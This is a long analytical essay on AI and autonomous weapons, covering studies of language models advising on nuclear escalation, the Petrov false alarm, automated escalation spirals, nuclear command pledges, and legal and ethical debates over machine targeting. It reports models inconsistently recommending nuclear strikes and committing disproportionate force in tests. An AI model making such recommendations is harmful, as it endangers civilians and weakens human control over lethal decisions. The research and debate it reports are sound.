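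Inconsistent answers may be the bigger problem for governments that want advice. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24% of them, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and neither in others. An aide who wanted a nuclear option could keep asking until one appeared. Models also chose a nuclear threat or strike 31% of the time when advising North Korea but 10% when advising the United States, though some of that gap may reflect real differences in strategy. Language can also matter, since *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommend a strike far less often when they reason in Japanese.

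These experiments can show that a model is unstable, or that a deadline or a goal changes its behaviour, but not how often a model would recommend a strike in a real crisis or whether a president would listen. Experts have not answered the benchmark's questions, and agreeing with experts would not prove a model right. Repeating a game thousands of times doesn't solve this. League and Dawson compare it to repeatedly weighing a steak with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a precise but wrong answer.

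### What Petrov did in 1983

The best-known argument for keeping people in charge comes from a crisis in 1983. Shortly after midnight on 26 September, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was monitoring the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites from a bunker south of Moscow. The computer reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more, and rated the warning as highly reliable. Petrov, who had no power to launch anything himself, was responsible for telling his superiors whether the warning was real. He told them it was a false alarm.

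He later said that he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, that he did not fully trust the new system, and that ground radars had not confirmed the launch. He put the odds of a real attack at about even. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected off high clouds as missile launches.

Petrov's judgement was valuable, but nobody knows whether war would have followed if he had reported an attack. His superiors and the Soviet leadership would still have had to decide to retaliate, and the radars would have continued to show nothing. The usual lesson, that a person saved the world from a machine, is therefore uncertain. A speaker on a Lawfare podcast describes several Cold War near misses in similar terms, with automated systems failing and people choosing not to escalate.

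A computer could also have done part of his reasoning. Suppose there was a one in 100,000 chance of an American attack on any given night, and the system raised a false alarm one night in 1,000. Even if it never missed a real attack, about 99% of its alarms would be false. Software programmed to account for this, and to assume that a real attack would be much larger, would also have rated the warning as probably false. But its designers would have had to anticipate the problem, and they had not foreseen that sunlight on clouds could cause a false alarm.

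People can also cause false alarms. In 1979 American warning computers displayed a massive Soviet attack because someone had loaded a training exercise into the live system. Petrov was useful because he had reasons for doubt that did not come from the satellites, and his job allowed him to act on them. An officer who saw only an AI system's summary of the evidence would not have had the radar reports and would have had little reason for distrust.

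### When automated forces answer each other

Petrov had a few minutes to think, but automated forces could fight a battle in less time. Suppose two rival navies patrol a strait with armed drones that return fire automatically. One drone mistakes a flare for a shot and fires. If each side answers every shot with an average of 1.5 of its own, the firing grows by a factor of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 with each full exchange. After ten exchanges, a single mistaken shot has become more than 3,000. If each exchange takes three seconds, this happens in half a minute, possibly before either government knows that fighting has begun.

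More generally, if one side returns *a* shots for each one it receives and the other returns *b*, the fighting grows when *a* × *b* is greater than 1 and dies out when it is less. Requiring a person to approve each reply does not necessarily reduce either number, because angry commanders can also hit back too hard. But it slows the exchange enough for somebody to notice the mistake and telephone the other side. Another option is to make the drones stop after a set number of shots until a person restarts them, much as stock exchanges suspend trading after a sharp fall. Navies may resist this, because an enemy who knew the limit could attack during the pause.

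The danger is greater if conventional fighting affects nuclear forces. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* warns that an attack on a rival state's military networks could blind it and trigger a "dead hand", a system the Soviet Union developed to launch nuclear weapons quickly and automatically. Nobody has yet seen a runaway exchange between automated forces, so these concerns are based on reasoning and analogy.

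Uncrewed weapons can also make restraint easier. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. That decision would have been much harder if a crew had died, but having time to make it also mattered.

### Would sparing soldiers lead to more wars?

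A government may also be more willing to start a fight if it would lose machines rather than soldiers. Noel Sharkey argues that the prospect of soldiers coming home in body bags has restrained American leaders since the Vietnam War, and that robots would weaken this restraint. Heller, who rejects most objections to autonomous weapons, calls this the most persuasive one. He thinks the effect is almost certainly real, especially in democracies, where voters turn against wars with heavy losses.

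Heller even strengthens the argument, citing experiments in which Western respondents supported military action less when they expected more foreign civilians to die. If autonomous weapons become more accurate than soldiers, they could therefore make war more acceptable by sparing civilians as well as troops, so this objection grows stronger as their use complies better with the law.

He still does not think the objection justifies a ban. A ban would use the risk to soldiers' lives to deter war, and if it failed, more soldiers would die, including those of a country defending itself, such as Ukraine. The same objection applies to high-altitude bombing, remotely piloted drones, long-range rockets and even sniper rifles, and states will not give all of these up.

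The second reply does not defeat the objection by itself, because a government that already has several ways to fight at little risk to its soldiers can still do harm by acquiring another. But it does show that the objection is mostly about keeping soldiers out of danger, not about who or what picks the target. The Tomahawk missiles that hit the school in Minab put no pilot at risk, and people had approved the target. Autonomy adds scale, since a small crew can launch far more weapons than it could steer by hand. A treaty that regulated only how weapons select targets would leave most of the problem in place.

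The size of the effect is also unknown, because the experiments measured support for hypothetical wars, not whether governments start more real ones. Autonomous weapons could prevent some wars by helping smaller countries deter invasion. They would probably matter most when a government is close to attacking and fear of casualties is holding it back.

### Promises about nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have now made such a commitment in some form. The exceptions are Israel and North Korea.

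In 2025 the United Nations General Assembly went further, demanding human control and oversight of the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, including those that use AI, until states have eliminated the weapons. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Six nuclear-armed states (France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) voted against, as did Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic.

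A resolution on lethal autonomous weapons passed at the same meeting by 164 votes to 6, but it mainly called for more work towards possible negotiations and committed states to little. The vote is therefore weak evidence of wider agreement about the battlefield. Agreement is wider on nuclear weapons in one respect, because most of the states that have them accept that a person must decide to use them, whereas many armed forces already let weapons choose individual targets.

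Nuclear powers lose little by accepting the principle. Leaders do not want to give up their greatest power, and a mistaken launch could destroy their own country. Launch decisions are also so rare that requiring human approval delays almost nothing. A state whose missile submarines can survive a first strike does not need to respond within seconds. But in a conventional battle, waiting for human approval could delay thousands of shots and give the advantage to an enemy that does not wait.

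France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States probably opposed the resolution because of its wording. They had promised to keep people in control of a decision, but the resolution covers whole systems, including communications networks that already rely heavily on automation. It also mentions eliminating nuclear weapons, a goal that nuclear powers do not want the General Assembly to press on them. Israel has a further reason for caution because it does not officially acknowledge having nuclear weapons.

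Under the narrower promise, a president could make the final decision alone and still depend on AI for the warning, the assessment of the enemy's intentions and the list of possible responses. In *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* (Hirsh, 2025), Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists says that, as far as his organisation can tell, the Pentagon has no standing guidance on whether or how to use AI in nuclear command. Such guidance could require that radar and satellite reports also reach decision-makers without passing through the same model, so that an officer in Petrov's position could check the computer's warning against them.

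## Which targeting decisions does the law of war assign to people?

The promises about nuclear weapons are recent and mostly political. For other attacks, lawyers argue over the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a treaty that governments adopted in 1977. Article 57, its rule on precautions, places several duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". At the time, those words could only have meant people. They leave open whether a person must make every legal judgement behind a strike, or may delegate some to a machine and answer for the results.

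In a December 2025 legal analysis, the ICRC takes the stricter view that people must determine whether the attacks they plan, decide on or carry out are lawful, because states and armed groups can act only through people. A machine may perform technical tasks, but a person must judge whether the target is a military objective and whether the machine's methods are good enough.

The ICRC is less strict about when the person must judge. It treats each engagement of a separate target as an attack that begins when someone activates the weapon, though it acknowledges that others disagree. So nobody has to approve each strike as it happens. But whoever launches the weapon must make sure beforehand that every strike it might make would be lawful, anywhere in the search area and at any time until it stops, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. If users cannot understand or predict what will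 trigger a strike, the ICRC considers launching the weapon equivalent to firing blind.

*The human nature of international humanitarian law*, a post on the ICRC's blog that does not represent its official position, discusses whether the law entitles victims to the "best protections possible" or the "best protections humanly possible". On the "humanly possible" standard, human judgement is part of obeying the law, and machines can only assist. On the "best possible" standard, using a weapon that told fighters from civilians more reliably than soldiers do would be a better way to apply the law, even if no person made the distinction. Heller (2023) thinks that Article 57, which requires constant care to spare civilians, would even oblige a state to use autonomous weapons if they reduced civilian casualties.

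The wording partly supports both sides. It assigns the decisions to people, but much of what it requires of them is practical, such as doing everything feasible to verify targets and choosing weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low. A commander who checked targets with an accurate machine would be carrying out the duty to verify them. The wording is much harder to reconcile with an attack in which no person judged whether the target was lawful.

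Much of the dispute is about what targeting judgements involve. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) describes the critics' core objection as being that computers cannot exercise the human-level judgement needed to tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. Heller replies that IHL mostly consists of yes-or-no categories, such as combatant or civilian, which usually depend on visible signs. Schwarz and Renic object that the drafters of IHL designed it around human capacities and limits. Heller agrees that people have to be able to follow it, and says that is why the categories are simple. Bo thinks that distinction and proportionality need contextual and evaluative judgements as well as classification. She also cites Taylor Woodcock's argument that an algorithm's output is not a judgement, an objection that would still apply however accurate the algorithm became. How far Heller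 or Bo is right depends on the targeting decision.

### Is this a military objective?

An object is a lawful target only if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying or capturing it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank usually qualifies by its nature. A hotel can qualify by its use while troops are staying in it, and a bridge by its purpose if enemy forces are about to cross it.

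Heller's account works well for tanks. He points out that soldiers and software both have to compare a vehicle with what tanks and trucks look like to avoid mistaking a pickup for a tank. The ICRC accepts that objects of a military nature are easier to tell apart from civilian ones. A weapon that responds to the sonar signature and shape of an enemy submarine is unlikely to attack a merchant ship. But a weapon that targets utility trucks used by soldiers could easily hit similar trucks full of fleeing civilians.

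His account fails for the bridge because the bridge's legal category depends on what the enemy intends. The bridge looks the same whether or not a column is on its way, so an analyst has to infer the plan from troop movements or intercepted orders. Bo is right that the law requires more than classification, but this doesn't show that only a person could make the inference, since software can also compare troop movements and read intercepted messages. Her point is a strong objection to a munition that carries only a camera and a library of shapes, and a weaker one to a system with access to current intelligence.

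### Is this person a fighter?

Enemy soldiers are lawful targets because of their status, which a uniform normally shows. Heller notes that even critics such as Human Rights Watch expect machines to have less trouble recognizing uniforms. It is harder to judge whether a civilian is a lawful target, because civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities.

Heller uses the ICRC's own 2009 guidance to argue that recognising direct participation does not generally require reading a person's intentions, as critics often say it does. The guidance defines participation by specific hostile acts, such as firing at the enemy, marking targets or delivering ammunition to the front line. The act must be designed to support one side, but this refers to the act's objective purpose and generally not to the person's state of mind. A villager who carries shells to a gun crew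 is taking part even if he hates the war.

A case in the ICRC's newer analysis is harder for him. A civilian who steals weapons from a military base keeps his protection if he means to sell them for his own gain, but may lose it during the theft if he is taking them to help the enemy. Even if purpose is objective in the legal sense, a camera would record the same actions in both cases. *Targeting People* (2019), by the disarmament group Article 36, raises a similar objection to "signature strikes", in which drones attack unidentified men whose behaviour fits a pattern. The categories that sensors and software can detect do not match the legal definitions of who may be attacked.

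In the example of the boys with toy guns, Heller's view of whether a person would do better than a machine depends on the task. Pointing a toy at a soldier is not direct participation, so if the guns are visibly toys, the task is to recognise an object. If they look real but the mother shouts to her sons to stop playing, the task is to understand her words, and translation software might do that better than a foreign soldier. But if the guns look real and she shouts nothing clear, the task is to work out from her fear and the boys' movements that this is a game, and Heller concedes that a person would be better at this.

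He then argues that a frightened, exhausted soldier would probably get it wrong too. That is a good reply under the "best possible" standard, because what matters is whether the boys are more likely to survive with a soldier or a machine. But under the "humanly possible" standard, it only shows that the soldier needs more help.

### Has this person surrendered or been wounded?

The Protocol forbids attacks on anyone who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender". Robert Sparrow argues in *Twenty Seconds to Comply* that the signs of surrender vary between countries and types of unit, so recognising it fundamentally means recognising an intention. Heller thinks this misreads the rule. A soldier who privately wants to give up but keeps his rifle raised is still a lawful target, and one who raises his hands is protected even if the enemy suspects a trick. An official commentary lists the usual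 signals, including laying down arms and raising hands on land, waggling an aircraft's wings, and lowering the flag at sea.

Heller is right that the law protects people who show that they are surrendering, whatever they privately intend. But the signs of surrender are less settled than his list suggests. According to the ICRC, some states, including Belgium and France, treat a white flag as surrender, while others, including Canada and the United States, treat it as a request to negotiate. Movements can also be ambiguous, since a soldier lowering a rifle to the ground may briefly look to a sensor like one about to raise it to his shoulder.

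False surrender is a problem for soldiers as well as machines. Heller observes that fighters would have abandoned the trick long ago if people could reliably see through it. He sees no reason why a machine should be slower than a soldier to recognise a hand reaching for a dropped weapon.

His argument is weakest for the wounded, who are protected even if they signal nothing. An unconscious soldier makes no gesture, and one in great pain may wave his arms incoherently or crawl towards enemy lines for help. Recognising such a person means judging what he is still able to do. A list of surrender signals would not help a machine make that judgement, which soldiers also get wrong.

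These problems arise even where there are no civilians. Suppose a swarm of drones attacks a trench that holds only uniformed troops. The first explosions knock some soldiers unconscious, and others drop their rifles. If the remaining drones still target anything shaped like a soldier, they will attack people whom the law now protects. The ICRC warns that large-scale use of such weapons could violate the ban on fighting so as to leave no survivors.

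For such reasons, the ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic combat situation in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of breaking the law. Because this is a judgement about risk, better recognition software could change it, but the ICRC doubts that a general target profile could ever cover all the ways people show that they are out of the fight. It wants a new treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people.

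### Is the expected harm excessive?

Proportionality involves estimating the civilian harm and the military advantage, then judging whether the harm is excessive in comparison. Machines can help most with estimating the harm, because militaries already have methods for this that programmers could build into a weapon. These calculations can easily miss indirect harm, which the rule covers if it is foreseeable. An attack on a power station may be disproportionate because a hospital across town will lose electricity, even if the weapon's camera shows nobody nearby.

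The military advantage of an attack depends on the state of the battle. Destroying a radar may matter a great deal an hour before an air raid and very little after it. In 2013 the legal scholar Michael Schmitt, who has defended autonomous weapons, thought machines were unlikely to assess military advantage robustly in the near future. Language models can now read battle reports, so his forecast is less certain. But in the tests by Li and colleagues, disproportionate force was the models' most common violation.

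The comparison is harder still because civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit. Elliot Winter has proposed converting both into lives. Under his method, an attack on a rocket launcher that would kill two civilians and save five people would pass. But somebody must still decide whether a soldier's life counts for as much as a civilian's, and some harms and advantages cannot be converted into lives. Jeroen van den Boogaard gives the example of wrecking vital civilian infrastructure to destroy one tank with four soldiers. Heller, too, rejects Winter's method as a general solution.

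Lawyers often ask what a reasonable military commander would have decided with the information available at the time. The test depends on the harm expected before the attack, so an attack does not become unlawful merely because it killed more people than anyone could have expected. Two commanders may weigh the same strike differently and both be reasonable, so there is no single right answer for software to learn. If the test concerns only the decision itself, a machine could pass by staying within the range that reasonable commanders would accept, but if a commander must actually have weighed the harm, a machine's output is not enough by itself.

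### Can a commander set the limit in advance?

A person can keep the judgement by setting a limit on civilian harm before launch. Anderson and Waxman (2017), in *Debating Autonomous Weapon Systems, Their Ethics, and Their Regulation Under International Law*, imagine a weapon that estimates civilian harm and holds fire if the estimate exceeds a certain level. The commander would decide how much harm the target justified, and the weapon would only estimate how much the attack would cause.

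This works only while the target's value stays the same. Suppose a commander judges that destroying a launcher about to shell a town would justify an expected two civilian deaths, and sets the limit at two. If the launcher has used up its rockets an hour later, it is hardly worth attacking, but the limit would still allow two deaths. To be safe, the commander must base the limit on the lowest value the target could have during the search, which will often mean setting it at zero.

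With a limit of zero expected civilian harm, nobody has to weigh civilian lives against military advantage during the search. If an attack on a military objective is expected to cause no civilian harm, the expected harm cannot be legally excessive, however small the military gain. But the weapon would pass up many lawful attacks, and civilians hidden from its sensors would still be at risk.

Setting a limit for each strike can also lead commanders to overlook the total number of civilian deaths. A weapon allowed to kill up to two civilians per launcher could kill 20 while destroying ten launchers, and destroying the tenth may matter much less than destroying the first. Some states say that commanders should assess the military advantage of an attack as a whole. The ICRC accepts this within limits. If several munitions are used to attack radars as part of one operation against an air-defence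 network, the advantage of each strike may include its contribution to disabling the network. Unrelated strikes during the same flight have to be justified separately.

Some critics object to machines making this judgement, however well they do it. Peter Asaro argues that weighing lives against military aims partly sets their value, a moral act that needs an informed person. Heller answers that soldiers are no better at such assessments, and that many military lawyers doubt whether people can truly apply the test. He adds that more accurate weapons would leave less harm to weigh, and that some cases are easy, such as an attack on an enemy leader so important that only massive civilian harm would be excessive.

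These replies address how well people and machines judge, but Asaro's objection is about who has the authority to judge. Most people would not let a program replace a jury merely because juries make mistakes. The objection is weaker when a person sets the limit in advance, because that person has decided what the target is worth and can explain why. It applies fully to a weapon that itself calculates how many civilian casualties a target justifies.

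### Must the attack be stopped?

Article 57 continues to apply after launch, so attackers who learn that a strike would be unlawful must call it off if they feasibly can. An example based on the ICRC's bus shows how this duty applies to a weapon that searches for a long time.

At 10:00 an officer launches a munition to search for two hours for a bus that is carrying enemy soldiers. At 11:00 the soldiers get off and the bus returns to civilian use. The bus is a military objective until then, but a later attack would hit a civilian bus and may kill its passengers. If the munition is equally likely to find the bus at any moment in the two hours, there is a 50% chance that it will strike a civilian vehicle, even if its software always identifies the right bus.

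An officer who knew about the 11:00 change should have ended the search by then. Suppose the officer knew only that the army had borrowed the bus for a while, and that it was equally likely to return to civilian use at any moment before noon. The chance that it has already done so when the munition strikes depends on the length of the search:

| Length of search | Chance that the bus is civilian when struck |
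|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 12.5% |
| 1 hour | 25% |
| 2 hours | 50% |

On the ICRC's reading, the officer has to allow for this at launch because the change was foreseeable. If nobody could have foreseen it, the launch may have been lawful even though the strike killed civilians. A tank would pose far less of a problem because it would still be a military target at noon.

Now suppose that at 11:10 another drone films the soldiers walking away. If the officer has a working link to the munition, Article 57 requires the officer to call it off. Without a link, the officer may be unable to do anything more. But the ICRC argues that using an autonomous weapon cannot excuse a failure to take precautions that another available weapon would have allowed. The officer may therefore have been obliged to choose a weapon that could be recalled. A timer that shuts the munition down helps, but the ICRC does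 not think such a feature is enough by itself to satisfy the duty to take precautions.

Other weapons have the same weakness to a smaller degree. Heller points out that a cruise missile can fly for 15 minutes, long enough for civilians to arrive. People can also rely on old information when no autonomous weapon is involved, as they did with the school in Minab. The bus case is dangerous because the information stays fixed from launch while the search continues. A munition that received the drone's film and acted on it could do better than a crew working from the morning's target list.

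### Permission to kill is not a duty to kill

Even a machine that made all these decisions correctly might use force where a soldier would hold back. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) accept for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons could follow the law as well as people or better. They point out that the law permits attacks on enemy soldiers but does not require them, so a soldier may hold fire for any reason, or for none that he can explain. They argue that an autonomous weapon would systematically use force to the full extent that the law allows.

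Shany and Shereshevsky take their example from George Orwell, who fought in the Spanish Civil War. Orwell had a lawful shot at an enemy soldier who was running along a trench, holding up his trousers with both hands. He did not fire, partly because a man in that state seemed to him a fellow creature and not a "Fascist". Shany and Shereshevsky want to preserve the possibility that someone will depart from the expected course. Their argument does not depend on soldiers being kind, since soldiers also act from anger and fear. They conclude that a person should be able to intervene in the targeting decision while the weapon is engaging its target.

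Commanders could program some restraint, for example by telling a weapon to spare soldiers who carry no rifle. A fixed instruction would save some people, but it would leave no one free to make an unforeseen exception. A larger difficulty is that existing law allows soldiers to show mercy but does not guarantee that anyone will be able to, and bomber crews seldom are. Shany and Shereshevsky also acknowledge that IHL is pragmatic. For instance, it binds aggressors and defenders equally because this reduces suffering. That approach seems to favour whichever weapon causes less harm.

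Shany and Shereshevsky therefore find only some support for their requirement in the general principles of IHL, and more in human rights law, which protects life and dignity in peace and war. IHL normally takes priority in combat because it is the more specialised law. They suggest that human rights law could take priority on this question, because IHL's drafters did not anticipate machines that choose targets. The United Nations Human Rights Committee, of which Shany was then a member, commented in a document on the right to life that autonomous weapons without human compassion and judgement raise "difficult legal and ethical questions", but it did not declare them unlawful.

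Human rights law sets a much clearer limit on policing. Police may use force only when it is absolutely necessary and as a last resort, and the ICRC says autonomous weapons that target people would probably be incompatible with this. An army occupying a town may have to fight and keep order in the same streets. A weapon that recognised enemy uniforms might identify lawful targets during the fighting. At a demonstration the next day, neither a person's clothes nor a rifle on his shoulder would justify shooting him. Someone would have to judge whether he was about to hurt anybody and whether there was another way to stop him.

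## Is killing by machine wrong even if it is more accurate?

Suppose three enemy soldiers on a hillside are firing a mortar at a camp. A drone pilot far away watches them on a screen, recognises the mortar and fires a missile. Now suppose instead an officer in the camp launches an autonomous drone to search the hillside for mortar crews. Its software picks out the same three men and fires the same kind of missile at the same moment. Assume both strikes are lawful, and that each kills the three men and harms nobody else.

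Several philosophers and lawyers think an autonomous strike is wrong in a way that a pilot's strike is not, even if both have the same results. Someone who judges only by results would have no reason to prefer either strike. Their objection is deontological, meaning that they consider some acts wrong in themselves, even when those acts bring better results, so improving the software would not remove it.

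Some critics' argument that killing in war is honourable only if the killer risks his own life fails for two reasons. Heller points out that it would rule out most modern warfare, including high-altitude bombing. It also gives the wrong answer in the hillside case, where the officer in the camp is in more danger than the pilot.

### Must a person decide afresh each time?

Christof Heyns made the best-known argument from human dignity. It runs roughly as follows:

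1. The decision to kill someone is so grave that a human being must make it afresh each time.
2. A machine has no morality and cannot die, so it cannot do justice to the gravity of that decision.
3. When an autonomous weapon picks out a person, no human being has decided on that person's death.
4. The attack therefore treats the person as "an object eligible for mechanized targeting", even if the weapon is more accurate than a soldier.

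Peter Asaro reaches a similar conclusion from the nature of law. He thinks that laws with moral content are meant for people to interpret, according to *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* (Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, 2020). Due process, for example, includes a right to question whether a rule suits the case and to appeal to human understanding. The men on the hillside cannot appeal to the pilot, but he, unlike the software, can ask on their behalf whether the rule that permits him to kill mortar crews should apply to them now.

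Heller replies that autonomous weapons do not decide anything and only follow targeting rules that people gave them. On this view, the officer decided to kill whoever was operating a mortar on that hill, and the drone carried out that decision.

Robillard (2017), in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, turns this reply into a dilemma. If a weapon can respond to moral reasons and bear responsibility, it is a genuine agent, and people may wrong it by reprogramming it or making it fight. If it cannot, the decisions belong to the people who designed and used it. He favours the view that the weapons are not agents. He thinks it makes no moral difference whether a decision procedure runs as software or is carried out by workers in an office building.

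The instrument reply refutes the claim that no human decided to kill. It does not fully answer Heyns, because the officer decided about mortar crews in general and had never seen these three men. The ICRC made a similar point in 2018.

But armed forces have long killed people whom nobody had considered individually. Heller gives the example of the Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s. A helicopter crew can release it after a sonar contact, and it then seeks any submarine within range. On land, soldiers use "reconnaissance by fire", shooting at a suspected hiding place to make any enemy there move or shoot back. Heller cites Dieter Birnbacher, who notes that all the features that seem to make autonomous weapons a threat to dignity can be present in conventional acts of war.

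The camp could have answered the mortar with artillery, for instance. Radar would trace the shells back to the hillside, and gunners would bombard the spot without seeing who was there. They would consider the three men no more closely than the officer with the drone did, and would be more likely to kill a passing shepherd. Anyone who condemns the drone because nobody considered these particular men must condemn the artillery too.

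The gunners, however, fire at a crew that they have good reason to think is there now, while the drone might search for hours and find men who arrived long after its launch. This is a difference of degree, so it supports limits on how long and how widely a weapon may search, but does not show that using such a weapon is wrong in principle.

### What would the victims prefer?

Dignity belongs to the person who dies, so it seems natural to ask what that person would want. Ozlem Ulgen, another critic, cites evidence from drone strikes in Yemen that people suffer more psychological harm when the threat comes from machines rather than soldiers. Heller answers that this evidence does not show people fear autonomous machines more than piloted ones. The men on the hillside could not tell which kind was attacking them, because the missile would look the same.

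Even in close combat, some people might prefer to be killed by a machine. Duncan MacIntosh suggests that a human killer can add to a victim's anguish, because the victim knows that the killer could show pity and will not. Jens David Ohlin notes that a machine would not act out of hatred for the victim's race or religion. Heller adds that an accurate machine might kill instantly, while many people die slowly from bayonet wounds or badly aimed bullets.

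Preferences matter most for people who might survive. Brian Williams has argued that civilians in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes to operations by the Pakistani army, which were far more destructive. Robert Sparrow responds in *Robots and Respect* (2016) that such consent is coerced, because the civilians must choose between two threats and probably did nothing to cause either. He is right that their preference would not justify an attack. But if an attack will happen either way, a villager's wish for the kind less likely to kill her is a strong reason to choose it, and respecting her dignity includes taking that wish into account.

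### Do soldiers owe respect to the enemies they kill?

Sparrow's own argument also covers enemy soldiers, whom the law allows an army to kill. He builds it on a 1972 essay by the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who thought that even in war, whatever we do to people intentionally must be aimed at them as persons. Sparrow's argument begins like this:

1. A soldier may kill an enemy only in a way that acknowledges the enemy's humanity.
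2. This requires somebody to consider what makes the enemy a legitimate target, and to recognise that he might have a right not to be attacked.
3. When an autonomous weapon chooses a target, nobody does this.
4. The attack is therefore disrespectful, however reliably the weapon tells soldiers from civilians.

Sparrow himself raises the instrument reply. An officer who launches a cruise missile at a set of coordinates probably does not know who is there, and a mine kills whoever triggers it. If those attacks can be compatible with respect, he sees no clear reason why an officer could not respect the people an autonomous weapon kills. He is less sure about future weapons complex enough to seem like agents.

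Skerker and colleagues think Sparrow may also have missed Nagel's point, which was mainly about why attackers target someone. On their reading, attackers respect a man if they target him for something he chose to do, such as becoming a combatant, and not for his ethnicity or location. Both strikes on the hillside pass this test because both target the men for operating a mortar.

Sparrow therefore adds an argument from social convention. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes him no suffering, but it is a war crime because it expresses contempt for his humanity. Shared attitudes partly determine what counts as contempt. Sparrow cites a survey that found high levels of hostility to robots that kill, and concludes that sending one expresses profound disrespect, whatever the officer privately feels. If the drone is the officer's means of killing, people may judge that means, as they judge poison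 gas, even though the missile is the same in both strikes.

This argument does distinguish between the two strikes, but it depends on attitudes that can change. If the public grew used to autonomous weapons, this objection to using them would no longer apply. Survey respondents may also oppose the weapons because they fear that robots will make mistakes. To test the argument, a pollster would have to describe two strikes with identical results and ask whether one was more disrespectful. Sparrow concedes that relying on convention makes the case "much weaker than critics might prefer", though he thinks it is strong enough to justify a treaty banning the weapons.

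### Does it matter why the killer kills?

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, offer two objections. The first is that no list of rules can capture moral judgement, so a machine that follows rules will sometimes make moral mistakes. That does not help with the hillside, where the machine made no mistake. Their other objection would apply even there:

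1. People who kill in war should do so for the right reasons.
2. Acting for a reason requires mental states, such as beliefs and desires.
3. A machine has no such states.
4. There is therefore a serious moral objection to letting a machine choose whom to kill, even if it chooses correctly.

Purves and colleagues support this with two imaginary soldiers who kill only lawful targets. One is a racist who kills out of hatred, and the other is a sociopath who is unmoved by moral reasons. Most people would object if an army recruited such men on purpose, even if their conduct was faultless. Purves and colleagues think deploying autonomous weapons is troubling in a similar way.

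They do not treat the objection as absolute, and think it might well be outweighed if autonomous weapons could be expected to cut civilian deaths in a conflict from 10,000 to 1,000. They also accept that a landmine that could tell soldiers from civilians would face an objection that an ordinary landmine does not, because only the smarter mine chooses whom to kill. This is awkward, since they would count the mine's ability to spare civilians as a moral improvement, and it is odd that the same ability should create a new objection.

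The oddity suggests that the argument overstates the machine's agency. Robillard makes a related criticism in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017). If the people who program and launch a weapon make the real decision, their reasons are the ones that matter. The officer launched the drone to stop shells from falling on the camp, which is as good a reason as the pilot's.

Two of the three people who made this argument later conceded, in work with Michael Skerker, that it "cuts both ways", because a machine that cannot act for the right reasons also cannot act for the wrong ones. If most soldiers killed from evil motives, the argument would favour replacing them with machines. Heller quotes a participant in remote warfare who called it "like a video game" and said that it could get "a little bloodthirsty". A single remark does not show how common this attitude is, and someone who enjoys the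 work may still be trying to protect his comrades. But it does suggest that having a person choose the target does not guarantee good motives.

### Can a soldier hand over permission to kill?

A newer argument by Skerker and colleagues avoids this problem because it depends on what a killer can understand, not on his motives. They start by arguing that soldiers may kill each other because soldiers on each side give up their right not to be attacked by the other.

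They argue that soldiers can give this permission only to beings who can bear the same duties. Such a being must understand what a life is worth to the person living it, and a machine cannot, because it has no projects of its own and no sense of its own mortality. An officer cannot pass the permission to a machine either, just as an accountant who may read a client's papers may not send them to another firm. On this account, the officer with the drone violates the rights of the three men. The pilot does not, even if he feels nothing at the time, because he can understand what he is doing.

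The agreement is imaginary, so its terms depend on what soldiers would reasonably accept. A soldier choosing in advance might well accept autonomous weapons if they were better than people at recognising surrender. Skerker and colleagues say they omit the more complex argument needed for conscripts, who never volunteered.

A bigger difficulty is that the argument works only if the drone is more than a tool but less than a moral agent. Its proponents grant that an unsophisticated weapon is only the means by which a soldier kills, so their objection covers only machines sophisticated enough to follow the rules of war. It seems to follow, implausibly, that improving the drone until it could recognise surrender might turn a permissible strike into a violation of its victims' rights.

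### Must someone be free not to shoot?

Alex Leveringhaus accepts much of the instrument reply. In *What's So Bad About Killer Robots?* (2018), he describes autonomous weapons as executors of targeting decisions that their programmers have made. He worries about how they carry out those decisions, because a machine lacks a soldier's freedom to hold fire. Leveringhaus values that freedom even when the law permits the killing, so on his view replacing the soldier loses something valuable even if the machine never breaks the law.

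This identifies a real difference between the two strikes. The pilot could see these particular men and could have spared them, although he fired anyway and the result was the same. The officer could also have chosen not to launch the drone, but had to decide before anyone knew whom it would find.

However, gunners who bombard the hillside have no more chance to respond to what the men are doing. The freedom that lets soldiers spare a lawful target also lets them kill an unlawful one. The legal scholar Robin Geiss has suggested that the irrationality of a human decision to kill may even be part of what gives it moral substance, but this is unlikely to reassure civilians, whom an irrational soldier might shoot.

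Leveringhaus gives a good argument for a human veto, but not for a rule that people must select every target. Even if software had found the men, an officer who could watch the drone's camera and call off the attack would still be free to spare them. The veto would preserve the freedom Leveringhaus values only if the officer could see the men in time and spare them without being punished.

### Understanding and systematic killing

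Schwarz and Renic reject the comparison with older weapons. They argue that the systems that most worry critics use much broader criteria to identify targets than a homing torpedo does, and act with far more autonomy. They also think that a soldier who fires blindly at a suspected position differs from a machine because, even if he does not know who is there, he understands what it means to kill a human being and can take responsibility for it.

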